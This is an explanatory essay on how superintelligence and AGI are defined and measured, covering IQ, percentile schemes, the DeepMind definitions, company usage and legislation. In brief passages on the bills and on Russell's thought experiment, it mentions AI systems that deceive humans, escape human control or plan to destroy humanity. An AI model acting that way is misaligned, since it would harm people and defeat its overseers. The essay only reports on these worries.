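# How superintelligence is defined and measured against human intelligence

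## What is meant by intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, usually imagined as a computer program, that thinks far better than humans in almost every respect. The term is defined relative to human ability, not by a fixed amount of thinking power. Psychologists have been comparing people's intelligence for more than a century, and AI researchers have been building machines they call intelligent for about seventy years. The two groups mean different things by "intelligence", and much confusion about superintelligence comes from applying one group's numbers or intuitions to the other's work.

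### Intelligence as a difference between people

Psychologists who measure intelligence mostly study how people differ. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's results in several subjects and found that children who did well in one tended to do well in the others. He expressed this in correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two results rise and fall in perfect step. Classics and French correlated at 0.83, Classics and music at 0.63, and the weakest pair, music and telling musical pitches apart, at 0.40. Spearman proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g* for "general factor", contributes to all mental performance.

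The proposal makes a prediction that anyone can check by hand. Each subject has a "loading", which is its correlation with *g*. If *g* is the only thing two subjects share, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings:

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Classics has a loading of 0.958 and French 0.882, so the two should correlate at about 0.84, and Spearman found 0.83. For Classics and music, the predicted correlation is 0.62 and he found 0.63. Other data fitted much less well, and later psychologists had to add further factors between *g* and the individual tests. A rival, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the same positive correlations could arise without a general ability if each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small, independent abilities. The correlations are among the best-established findings in psychology, but their cause is still unsettled. In modern sets of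 tests, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in performance between people.

The correlations behind *g* depend on differences between people, so an ability that every adult has to the same degree adds nothing to *g*, however much work the brain does to produce it. Telling a cup from a dog is roughly such an ability, and for decades it was very hard for computers. The statistics also give a person's *g* only relative to other people, not as an absolute amount.

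The intelligence quotient, or IQ, is an estimate of that standing. Early testers really did compute a quotient: they divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so that a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern testers have dropped the division. They give the test to a large sample of people of each age, put the results in order, and map that order onto a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. In outline:

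$$\mathrm{IQ} = 100 + 15\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here *p* is the share of the age group that the person outscores, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. Someone who outscores half the group gets 100, while outscoring 84 per cent gives 115 and outscoring about 98 per cent gives 130.

### Why the IQ scale does not stretch to machines

That formula does not measure an amount of thinking. Unlike length, IQ has no zero point and no fixed unit, so a person with an IQ of 100 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 50, and the step from 100 to 110 need not be the same size as the step from 150 to 160. Raw scores on IQ tests also rose through most of the twentieth century by the equivalent of about three points a decade, and testers kept resetting the average to 100, so a machine "with an IQ of 100" would match the average person of one particular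 year.

The IQ scale also has no people left to compare against at the level where the word "superintelligence" begins to apply. An IQ of 160 corresponds to roughly one person in 30,000, and psychologists distrust scores much above that because there are so few people to calibrate them against. On the same curve, an IQ of 200 would correspond to about one person in 76 billion, many times the number alive. For a system that outscores everybody, *p* equals 1 and the formula gives no finite answer. It therefore can't distinguish a system slightly better than the best human from one that is vastly better.

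IQ tests might still have a more modest use, which is to check whether machines have reached the ordinary human range. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) describes how the psychologist Detterman, editor of the journal *Intelligence*, argued for this after IBM's Watson program drew attention as a landmark in machine intelligence. In his view, a claim that a machine has human-level intelligence should be tested with the instrument psychologists already use for humans. Bringsjord and Schimanski, whose research programme is called "Psychometric AI", went further and counted an agent as intelligent only if it excels at every established, validated test of human intelligence.

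Solving an IQ question, such as completing a pattern of shapes, has little value in itself. The question is informative because people who do well on it also tend to do well at many other things. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that the tests assume the test-taker is not just a collection of special-purpose algorithms for IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a human, or even an ape, but a program made of such algorithms could get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything else.

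In 2007 this was mostly a thought experiment. A version of it is now a practical problem because language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text, learn from old tests and the material psychologists used to write them. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that human intelligence tests have no validity at all for machines, since memorising that material would be enough for a high score. This seems too strong, because a newly written, unpublished test would block plain memorisation, and a good result on it would be some evidence of ability. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) makes the milder and more defensible claim that tests made for people may mislead when given to an AI system, so researchers should check the assumptions behind each test and expect to need new tests. For example, reversing the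 order of the questions, which people would hardly notice, can substantially change a language model's answers. Processing speed, an ordinary part of human ability testing, may have no bearing on an AI system's cognitive abilities.

Better tests would not solve the problem with IQ scores, because a score would still be a rank among human beings.

### Intelligence as something a system can do

AI researchers usually assess intelligence by what a single system can do, without comparing it to a population. Some focus on tasks, such as translating a page, proving a theorem or winning a game. Others focus on goals. The researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, for example, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A third approach focuses on how readily a system learns a skill it did not have before. These approaches can give different results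 for the same machine. A program with a vast store of ready-made answers may do many tasks well but learn nothing new.

No definition of intelligence is generally accepted. Legg and Hutter collected more than seventy from across the sciences, and when two dozen prominent theorists in psychology were asked to define intelligence, they gave two dozen somewhat different answers. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six candidates, among them IQ, problem-solving, reward maximisation and learning efficiency. Chen wants a definition that gives "intelligent" the same meaning in "she is more intelligent than he" and "this AI agent is more intelligent than that one". If the meaning changes, the two sentences are about different concepts.

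Chen borrows his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one can be more or less satisfactory, but not simply right or wrong. Carnap gave four tests for the new concept: it should be close to the old one, exact, fruitful for science, and simple. In Chen's example, defining intelligence as the time needed to run 100 metres would be exact but would fail the test of closeness. A definition that relied on "memory" would have a less obvious problem, because the word means something different for computers, whose memory an engineer can expand, than it does for people, whose memory can't be expanded that way.

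Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. Many other definitions have been proposed, and there is no sign yet that the field will settle on this one. Carnap's point is more useful. A claim that machines have passed human intelligence may be true under one reasonable definition and false under another, without either side making a factual error.

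### A chess engine, an average adult and a hypothetical system

Three basic terms sort AI systems by how widely and how well they perform.

*Narrow AI* does one kind of task. A modern chess engine, for example, beats every living human player but cannot play even draughts unless a programmer adapts it. It has narrow superhuman performance, meaning that it far exceeds human ability in one domain and has no ability in others.

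An average adult loses to that engine every time but can learn a new card game in an evening, read a lease, notice that a friend is upset and plan a journey around a train strike. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), or human-level AI, means a machine about as capable as a person across most of that range of tasks. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview by the engineers' professional body, treats generality as the distinguishing property, meaning that the machine can apply what it has learned to unfamiliar tasks, which a narrow system cannot do.

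A *superintelligence* would have the breadth of a human adult and would outperform people at nearly everything, including scientific research and dealing with people, by something like the margin a chess engine has over them at chess. Nobody has built one yet.

Breadth is separate from level of ability, as the chess engine shows, and it comes in degrees. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, concedes that the "general" in AGI is problematic, because every real system, humans included, handles some kinds of problem better than others. This makes large language models hard to classify. They write, translate, program and answer questions about law, so they are clearly not "narrow", but whether they are "general" is disputed. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, some computer scientists have argued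 that these models already amount to AGI.

### Where the words came from

Researchers have measured machines against people since the field of AI began. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague and proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The game uses the human as the standard, so the best a machine can do is be mistaken for one.

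Fifteen years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person in intellectual activities. He argued that such a machine could design still better ones.

Researchers made little progress on either ambition over the following decades. Human-like machines proved elusive, according to IBM's explainer on AGI, while programs for particular tasks such as chess improved a great deal. Researchers who still wanted to build the broader kind of AI needed a name for it. Around 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject under the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for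 much the same idea, but philosophers had given that phrase another meaning, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Its opposite, "weak AI", also seemed an unfair name for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion. Goertzel liked the echo of the psychologists' *g* factor in "AGI", so the term has mixed the two senses of intelligence from early on.

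He learned later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on technology and security, for systems that "rival or surpass" the human brain. Goertzel and Pennachin's book likewise covered capabilities at the human level "and beyond". AGI therefore had no upper limit in its early uses. The now common practice of using AGI for the human level and superintelligence for anything above it developed later.

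The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "superintelligence" to a wide public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined it by comparison with the performance of the best human brains in practically every field. Much of the paper's forecast, however, is about hardware. Bostrom multiplied the brain's 10¹¹ neurons by about 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec's method, based on the retina, gave 10¹⁴. If computers kept improving at their usual pace, the fastest would match the brain between 2004 and 2008 on the lower estimate and between 2015 and 2024 on the higher. Supercomputers have since passed both estimates. Bostrom noted that software was a separate requirement, and the gain in computing power did not settle whether any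 machine could think as well as a person.

### What hangs on the definition

Forecasters, companies and legislators now use these terms. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median estimate for a 50% chance was around 2060. A less demanding definition would give an earlier date, and some computer scientists think language models already qualify as AGI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with the sole aim of building a safe superintelligence, and Meta opened its Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would halt work toward superintelligence beyond human control until a new federal department existed to oversee it. The bill also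 names precursors, such as AI systems that improve AI systems, which is probably wise because regulators might wait a long time for agreement that a machine had surpassed "human intelligence".

Anyone who claims that a machine has passed that point, or soon will, should answer three questions. The first is whether the machine is better than an average adult, the leading expert in each field, or a whole organisation of experts using computers. The second is whether it is better at making choices, learning from little data, working fast, or all of these. The third is what follows if the claim is true, in particular whether machines that make better decisions lead to machines that surpass human intelligence altogether, and whether that would make AI a different kind of thing from earlier technologies.

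## Definitions of superintelligence: which humans, which tasks, by how much

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thus specified whom the machine must beat (any one man), at what (all intellectual activities) and by how much (far). Later authors have had to specify the same three things, though they often leave one of them vague, and fairly small changes of wording determine whether a given machine counts as superintelligent.

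### Six definitions side by side

Bostrom's two best-known definitions use different comparisons. In 1998 he measured superintelligence against the best human brains. In his 2014 book he described an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", where "humans" could mean average adults or the leading specialists in each domain. Most adults can't interpret a brain scan or prove a theorem, so a machine could greatly exceed them in radiology and mathematics and still be worse than any working radiologist or mathematician.

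"Virtually all" is safer than Good's "all", because humans can already do some tasks as well as possible. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, describes superintelligent agents as better than humans at any task. No machine could meet that description literally, because two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a machine can do no better. A five-step scale from the literature on AI alignment handles such cases. It rates a machine in each domain as subhuman (worse than most people), par-human (about as good as most people), weakly superhuman (usually better than everybody and always better than most), strongly superhuman (better than everybody by a wide margin) or optimal (at the limit of what is possible). A superintelligence on this scale is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain.

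Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), replaced words like "greatly" with percentiles. Their Emerging level covers systems about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everybody. Each level has a narrow and a general form, and only a general Superhuman system, one that covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, is called superintelligence. Counting only skilled adults makes the percentiles considerably harder to reach. To judge a system's English writing, for example, they would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

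The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a ban on developing such AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and until the public strongly supports it.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (June 2026, since revised), gives the most demanding of the six definitions. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that beats large, coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

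| Definition | Compared with whom | On which tasks | By what margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any one person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans", unspecified | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly |
| Five-step scale | All humans | All cognitive domains | Wide, or optimal where there is no room above humans |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | All humans | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any |
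| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with 2010 technology | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Reliably better, and about ten times faster |

The definitions differ in the margin they require more than their wording suggests. A machine slightly better than everyone at everything would reach Morris and colleagues' top level, but it would be only weakly superhuman on the five-step scale. Percentiles, like IQ scores, can't measure how far a machine exceeds the best humans.

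"All humans" is also ambiguous. A machine might outperform each person individually, as a chess engine does, or it might outperform everybody working together, which is far harder in science or engineering. The open letter's wording fits either reading, while Good's "any man" clearly means one person at a time and Genewein and colleagues mean people working together.

### The DeepMind bar

Genewein and colleagues use a high standard for superintelligence, partly to avoid an argument about what counts as one system. A single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies of the same model working at once, and it would be odd to compare such a collective with one human expert. They instead compare it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and know-how of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do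 better than this group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 200,000 years of labour, and the machine would have about one year to beat the result. The paper compares the size of the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

In this definition, a collective's performance is the best that people could achieve by recruiting from the whole human population, even if the best team for the job is one person. One person can count as the team because a crowd can do worse than its best member. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move, so a machine that beat that crowd would not necessarily have beaten the best that humans could do.

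The 2010 date deals with a problem that the other five definitions ignore. People become more capable as their tools, education and textbooks improve, so "human performance" is a moving target. Since AI is itself one of the tools, the target can even move as fast as the machines do. Write *A* for the machine's performance at some task, and *H* for the best that people can do with every tool available to them. If the machine is among those tools, people can hand it the task and copy out the answer, so

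$$H \geq A$$

however capable the machine is. Under that comparison nothing could ever be superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues put the same point as an extreme case: people could reach superintelligent performance at any task by building a superintelligence first and then asking it. Experts limited to 2010 technology have no such machine to ask, and the authors judge that ten years would not be enough for them to build one.

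If the date is fixed, passing the test becomes less impressive over time. By 2040, an ordinary company with good software might outperform a research field of 2010, so a machine could pass the test and still be unremarkable for its time.

Another weakness of the speed condition is that it makes sense only for tasks where thinking is the slow part. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how clever the people running it are, and a superintelligence could save time only by finding a way to do without the trial.

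Nobody could run the full comparison, because it would mean assembling the experts, taking away their modern tools and waiting a decade. Any verdict would therefore rest on a judgement about what such a group would have achieved. That judgement would be easy if the machine were far more capable than the group, but little better than guesswork if the two were close. This is acceptable because the definition is meant to mark a level clearly above human intelligence, which doesn't require an exact threshold. It treats intelligence as a continuum, following the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's success over all computable tasks.

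Their lower marker, AGI, is less clearly defined. They describe it as roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks and equate it with the Competent level of Morris and colleagues, but that level is set at the median of *skilled* adults. This is a much higher standard for many tasks, such as computer programming, which the median adult cannot do.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a machine is superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. This definition doesn't require specifying a date or a number of people. Modern chess engines come close to meeting it in chess, since a grandmaster who overrules one usually makes the move worse.

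They rejected it for two reasons. It would set the bar higher, possibly much higher, because people might keep adding something useful to AI systems long after those systems had overtaken every unaided human group. It also encourages the mistaken idea that humans would be obsolete once they had no thinking left to contribute, when in fact somebody would still have to direct the machine toward results that people find worthwhile.

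The worry about a mistaken inference is a complaint about the name, and a better name would fix it. The height of the bar is a stronger reason to reject this version, though that depends on what the definition is for. One clear advantage of the rejected version is that researchers could test it by giving the same problems to the machine alone and to the machine with a team of people, then comparing the results.

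### AlphaFold, an all-round expert and a frontier model

Three cases show where the definitions agree and where they part.

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories had worked out roughly 190,000 structures by experiment over five decades. The predictions vary in accuracy and do not replace experiments, but AlphaFold might well beat tens of thousands of experts using 2010 technology at this task. It can do nothing else, and Genewein and colleagues name it as a system their definition excludes. Morris and colleagues put it in the narrow column of their top level.

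The all-round expert is a hypothetical machine that matches a good specialist in every field, from contract law to organic chemistry, but never exceeds that level.

The third case is a frontier model of late 2026, one of the most capable general-purpose systems that any company has built. Genewein and colleagues list recent results from AI systems, several obtained at great expense. The results include a claimed proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. No individual could have done the translation in that time. Genewein and colleagues still describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI.

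| Definition | AlphaFold | All-round expert | Frontier model, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | No, field by field; arguably yes, person by person | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | Yes, against average adults; no, against specialists | No, though arguable against average adults |
| Five-step scale | No | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues | No: superhuman but narrow | No: Expert or Virtuoso AGI | No: below Competent AGI, if the DeepMind report is right |
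| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No | No |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No, though arguably a lesser form of superintelligence | No: not yet AGI |

All six definitions exclude AlphaFold because they require breadth. They also exclude the frontier model, with the possible exception of Bostrom's, which does not specify which humans a system must outperform. A frontier model has a large lead over an average adult in law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, so someone who reads Bostrom's "domains of interest" as desk work could argue that it qualifies.

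An all-round expert, meaning a machine that only matches human specialists in every field, would still easily surpass any individual person, because no human is a good specialist in every field. But it would not surpass the specialists if the comparison were made field by field. Good's sentence allows both readings, although "all the intellectual activities" suggests that he meant field by field. Genewein and colleagues say that such a machine would arguably be a form of superintelligence, at an unnamed level between their AGI and their ASI.

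Under the DeepMind definition, a single superintelligence can consist of millions of instances, so whether the same software qualifies can also depend on how much hardware runs it and how well the copies work together. One copy of the all-round expert falls far short of the standard, but a million coordinated copies might meet it, even if no single copy outperformed a good human specialist, because they would far outnumber the tens of thousands of people in the comparison.

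An AI system that is an all-round expert could do most professional work, but a ban limited to systems that "significantly outperform all humans" would not cover it.

### Does "human" name anything definite?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects to defining machine intelligence by comparison with humans. People differ in ability, culture, upbringing, education and access to tools. There is no agreed list of tasks for comparing them with a machine, no agreed way to combine the results, and no fixed allowance of time or equipment. He therefore considers "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison with no definite meaning. He also agrees with Goertzel that humans are not fully general, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that any computer can do easily.

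Majumdar's main target is AGI, where the objection is strongest. Claiming that a machine is at human level requires choosing a representative human, and every choice is open to dispute. A claim of superintelligence can avoid this choice, because a machine that outperforms the best person at a task also outperforms everyone else.

The choice of tasks is harder to avoid. In Majumdar's notation, an agent *A* has an overall score

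$$\mathcal{G}_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

where τ is a task, μ is the mix of tasks, *B* is the allowance of computing, time and tools, and Π is how well the agent does at the task within that allowance. The score is an average over the mix. A machine that beats the best human at every single task has a higher average for every possible mix, so the choice of μ makes no difference. Most definitions require only "virtually all" tasks, however, and then it can matter a great deal.

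Suppose a machine scores 0.9 on nearly every kind of task, where the best humans score 0.6, but scores 0.2 on one kind where they score 0.8. If that kind makes up one per cent of the tasks, the machine averages 0.893 and the humans 0.602. If it makes up more than a third, the humans are ahead. Saying that a machine beats people at virtually everything therefore involves a judgement about how much the exceptions matter, and an employer, a general and a patient may weigh them differently.

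Majumdar concludes that claims of general intelligence without a stated mix of tasks and allowance of resources are "not false but undefined". That is a good reason to state both, but it doesn't show that comparisons with humans are meaningless. Genewein and colleagues supply much of what he asks for: the number of people, their level of skill, the number of years and the date of their tools. They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the set to tasks of current and future human interest. The comparison is then sociological, as Majumdar said, but whether a machine can outdo people at the things they care about is still a sensible question, and probably the one most readers of the word "superintelligence" have in mind.

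### Are individuals the wrong measure?

A second objection is that the comparison is meaningful but should not be with individual people. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, published a version of it in February 2026. Most claims about superhuman AI rest on whether a machine can write an essay, pass an exam or diagnose a disease as well as a person can. On this view, human intelligence is collective, as well as bodily and social, so beating individuals at tests is little evidence of whether machines will surpass it. No scientist works alone, because discoveries depend on shared methods, peer review and institutions. Language took thousands of years of social life to develop, and groups with diverse members and good coordination can outperform even their most capable member.

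Several of the definitions above are flawed because they compare machines with individual people rather than groups. Good's "any man however clever" is a much lower standard than it seems. The cleverest person alive could not design and build a modern microprocessor alone, while a company with a long chain of suppliers does it routinely. A machine could satisfy Good's definition and still be far less capable than a large company.

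This argument supports a higher bar for superintelligence, which the DeepMind definition already sets, but it doesn't show that machines cannot surpass human intelligence. The same article also says that AI systems process information in isolation, which was a weak claim even when it was published. Developers already run groups of AI agents that divide up work and criticise each other's results. Genewein and colleagues cite one such group that sets competing hypotheses against each other to find new uses for existing drugs. Language models also learn from what human collectives have written, much as an educated person does, although about 80 per cent of online content is in just ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

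These replies don't answer the whole objection. The article counts forming social bonds and reasoning together about right and wrong as part of human intelligence. Someone who defines intelligence that way can consistently deny that any machine has surpassed it, whatever the machine achieves. But that denial would be about membership of a human community, and would be compatible with a machine outperforming a research institute at its own work.

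The right comparison depends on what somebody wants to know. An employer thinking of replacing an accountant needs to know how the machine compares with one accountant. A government worried that a machine could out-plan its ministries and armed forces has to compare it with organisations.

### What the companies mean

In a 2023 post on governance, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Taken together, these definitions specify the comparison group only as "humans" and the margin only as "dramatically". More concretely, the three wrote in the same post that it was conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive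 work as one of the largest corporations. This is close to DeepMind's account, with "most" in place of "virtually all".

Meta has used "superintelligence" in two ways. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the company defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. He also published a letter that month promising "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would help each user pursue their own goals. The letter is about who would direct the technology and for what purpose, so a product could fit its description without being better than an expert at anything.

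Microsoft's use departs furthest from the six definitions. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, wrote in November 2025 that he wanted "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people, stay within limits, and tend to concentrate on particular domains, such as medicine. Under all six definitions, a system that beats every doctor at diagnosis but does little else would count as narrow superhuman performance, like AlphaFold. Suleyman left out breadth deliberately because he considers an unbounded, highly autonomous system too dangerous to build. His proposal may be sensible, but it applies "superintelligence" to the kind of narrow system the term was coined to exclude.

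### Definitions in bills and in an executive order

Legislators have less room for vagueness than chief executives because a court may have to decide whether a particular machine falls under the law. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Because either condition is enough, the ban is much wider than the usual definitions. A narrow program that could design a sufficiently deadly virus might be capable of destroying humanity, and would then count as a superintelligence even if it couldn't hold a conversation.

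The bill would also ban precursors, including systems that can deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These criteria are easier to test for than superiority to all humans, but they may be too easy to meet. A chatbot that can bluff in a game has some capacity to deceive humans, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how regulators interpreted that criterion.

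A temporary pause in the same bill uses a simpler trigger. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and that violators of the bill could face up to 20 years in prison. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, but nobody can calculate a system's intelligence that way. However, the number doesn't measure how the system compares with people. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, above the threshold. Landes gives the bill numbers as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and both versions were still in committee after the November 2026 midterm elections.

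Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier Senate bill in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that matches *or* exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, works autonomously for long periods, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A machine that only equalled people could therefore count as a superintelligence under the bill, although almost every researcher would call it AGI.

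On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which requires federal agencies to replace the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". He had said the week before that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", and The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the change as part of an effort to improve the technology's poor public image. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that the new name already had a specialized meaning in the field.

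The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the order gives "Super Intelligence" exactly the meaning that federal law already gives "artificial intelligence". That definition, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. It includes no comparison with humans. In a federal report, "Super Intelligence" therefore covers email spam filters as well as AlphaFold and every frontier model. The order does not alter any statute, place obligations on private parties, set penalties or require agencies to revise old regulations or contracts.

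Trump has since tried to extend the new usage. On 8 October he posted that the White House regards people who keep saying "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", and in late November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. According to the Straits Times, a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis, and could be challenged on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment.

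Perhaps the order's most consequential provision gave the president's science and technology adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send him proposed legislation defining "Super Intelligence" and an assessment of whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one for AI. The order does not specify whether the proposal will become public, as Arnold & Porter note, and in late November there was no public sign of it. Only Congress can change the statutory definition. If Congress replaced it with one that required superiority to humans, laws that now apply to AI in general could end up covering only machines that nobody has yet built.

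## Intelligence as the ability to make good decisions

Definitions of superintelligence rarely specify what a machine does better than people when it outperforms them at a task. Many AI researchers and economists would say that it makes better decisions. On this view, an agent, meaning anything that acts, is intelligent to the extent that its actions serve its goals. The agent can be a person, a company or a program, and how it reaches its decisions doesn't matter.

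### What makes a decision good

Suppose a concert organiser has to book a venue months in advance. Her profit, in thousands of dollars, will depend on the weather.

| Venue | Profit if dry | Profit if wet |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | 100 | 0 |
| Tent | 70 | 40 |
| Hall | 45 | 45 |

She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a dry day. The standard advice from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, is to average the possible profits for each venue, giving more weight to the more probable weather. The field averages 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, the tent averages 64, and the hall earns 45 whatever happens, so she should book the field. In general, the expected utility of an action *a* is

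$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

where *s* is a possible state of the world (here, dry or wet), *P*(*s*) is its probability, and *U* is the utility of the result, a number for how much the chooser wants it. In this example utility is simply profit.

Decision quality means how well a choice serves a goal given what the chooser could know, so a good decision can still turn out badly through bad luck. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by answering "Yes" and loses it by answering "No". By the 13th note, a sensible player says "Yes" every time, but doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive, but "Yes" was still the more intelligent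 answer.

Expected utility requires a probability, and the organiser may not have one she trusts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes two rules that don't need one. *Maximin* picks the action with the best worst case. Here that is the hall, which never earns less than 45. *Minimax regret* compares each venue's earnings with those of the best venue for the weather that occurs, and picks the venue whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. That shortfall is 45 for the field, 55 for the hall and 30 for the tent, so this rule picks the tent.

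Three sensible rules therefore lead the same person, with the same goal, to three different venues. Decision theorists do agree that nobody should choose an action if another is at least as good in every possible state and better in some, so she should not book a second hall that earns 40 in any weather. Beyond that, two agents can disagree about a choice without either being the worse decision-maker, which limits how finely anyone can rank agents by the quality of their decisions.

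The economists Dominitz and Manski think intelligence enters a decision when the chooser decides which states of the world are possible, before doing any arithmetic. They don't count the arithmetic as intelligence, because an abacus or a calculator helps people do it faster and nobody considers an abacus intelligent. People go wrong in deciding what is possible by ruling out too much, which Manski calls "incredible certitude", or by ruling out too little and ignoring what they know.

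Their example is an opinion poll from May 2024, in which 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached had responded. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't respond, one can conclude only that his support was between 0.7 and 99.4 per cent. Reporting 54.4 per cent assumes that people who ignore pollsters vote like people who answer them. Finding a realistic range between these extremes takes knowledge of the people who don't respond. Neither a bigger poll with the same response rate nor a faster computer would supply that knowledge.

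### Russell: decisions, not consciousness

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has used this idea of intelligence to explain what is worrying about advanced AI. In a 2014 comment for the website Edge, he wrote that the main concern was not consciousness but "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant the expected utility of the machine's actions.

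Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) uses a thought experiment to argue that predictions of what a machine will do don't depend on whether it is conscious. Suppose an expert analyses a program and finds that, once run, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys the human race. Learning that the program would also be conscious would not change the prediction. Likewise, a chess player who faces a strong engine will lose whether or not the engine experiences anything.

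This seems right as a claim about what machines can do. Whether a machine is conscious could still matter a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but that is a separate question from how its abilities compare with theirs. Legg and Hutter likewise think consciousness, emotion and creativity matter to intelligence only as far as they affect performance. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter accept the odd consequence that such a machine would be intelligent if it succeeded across a wide enough range of problems.

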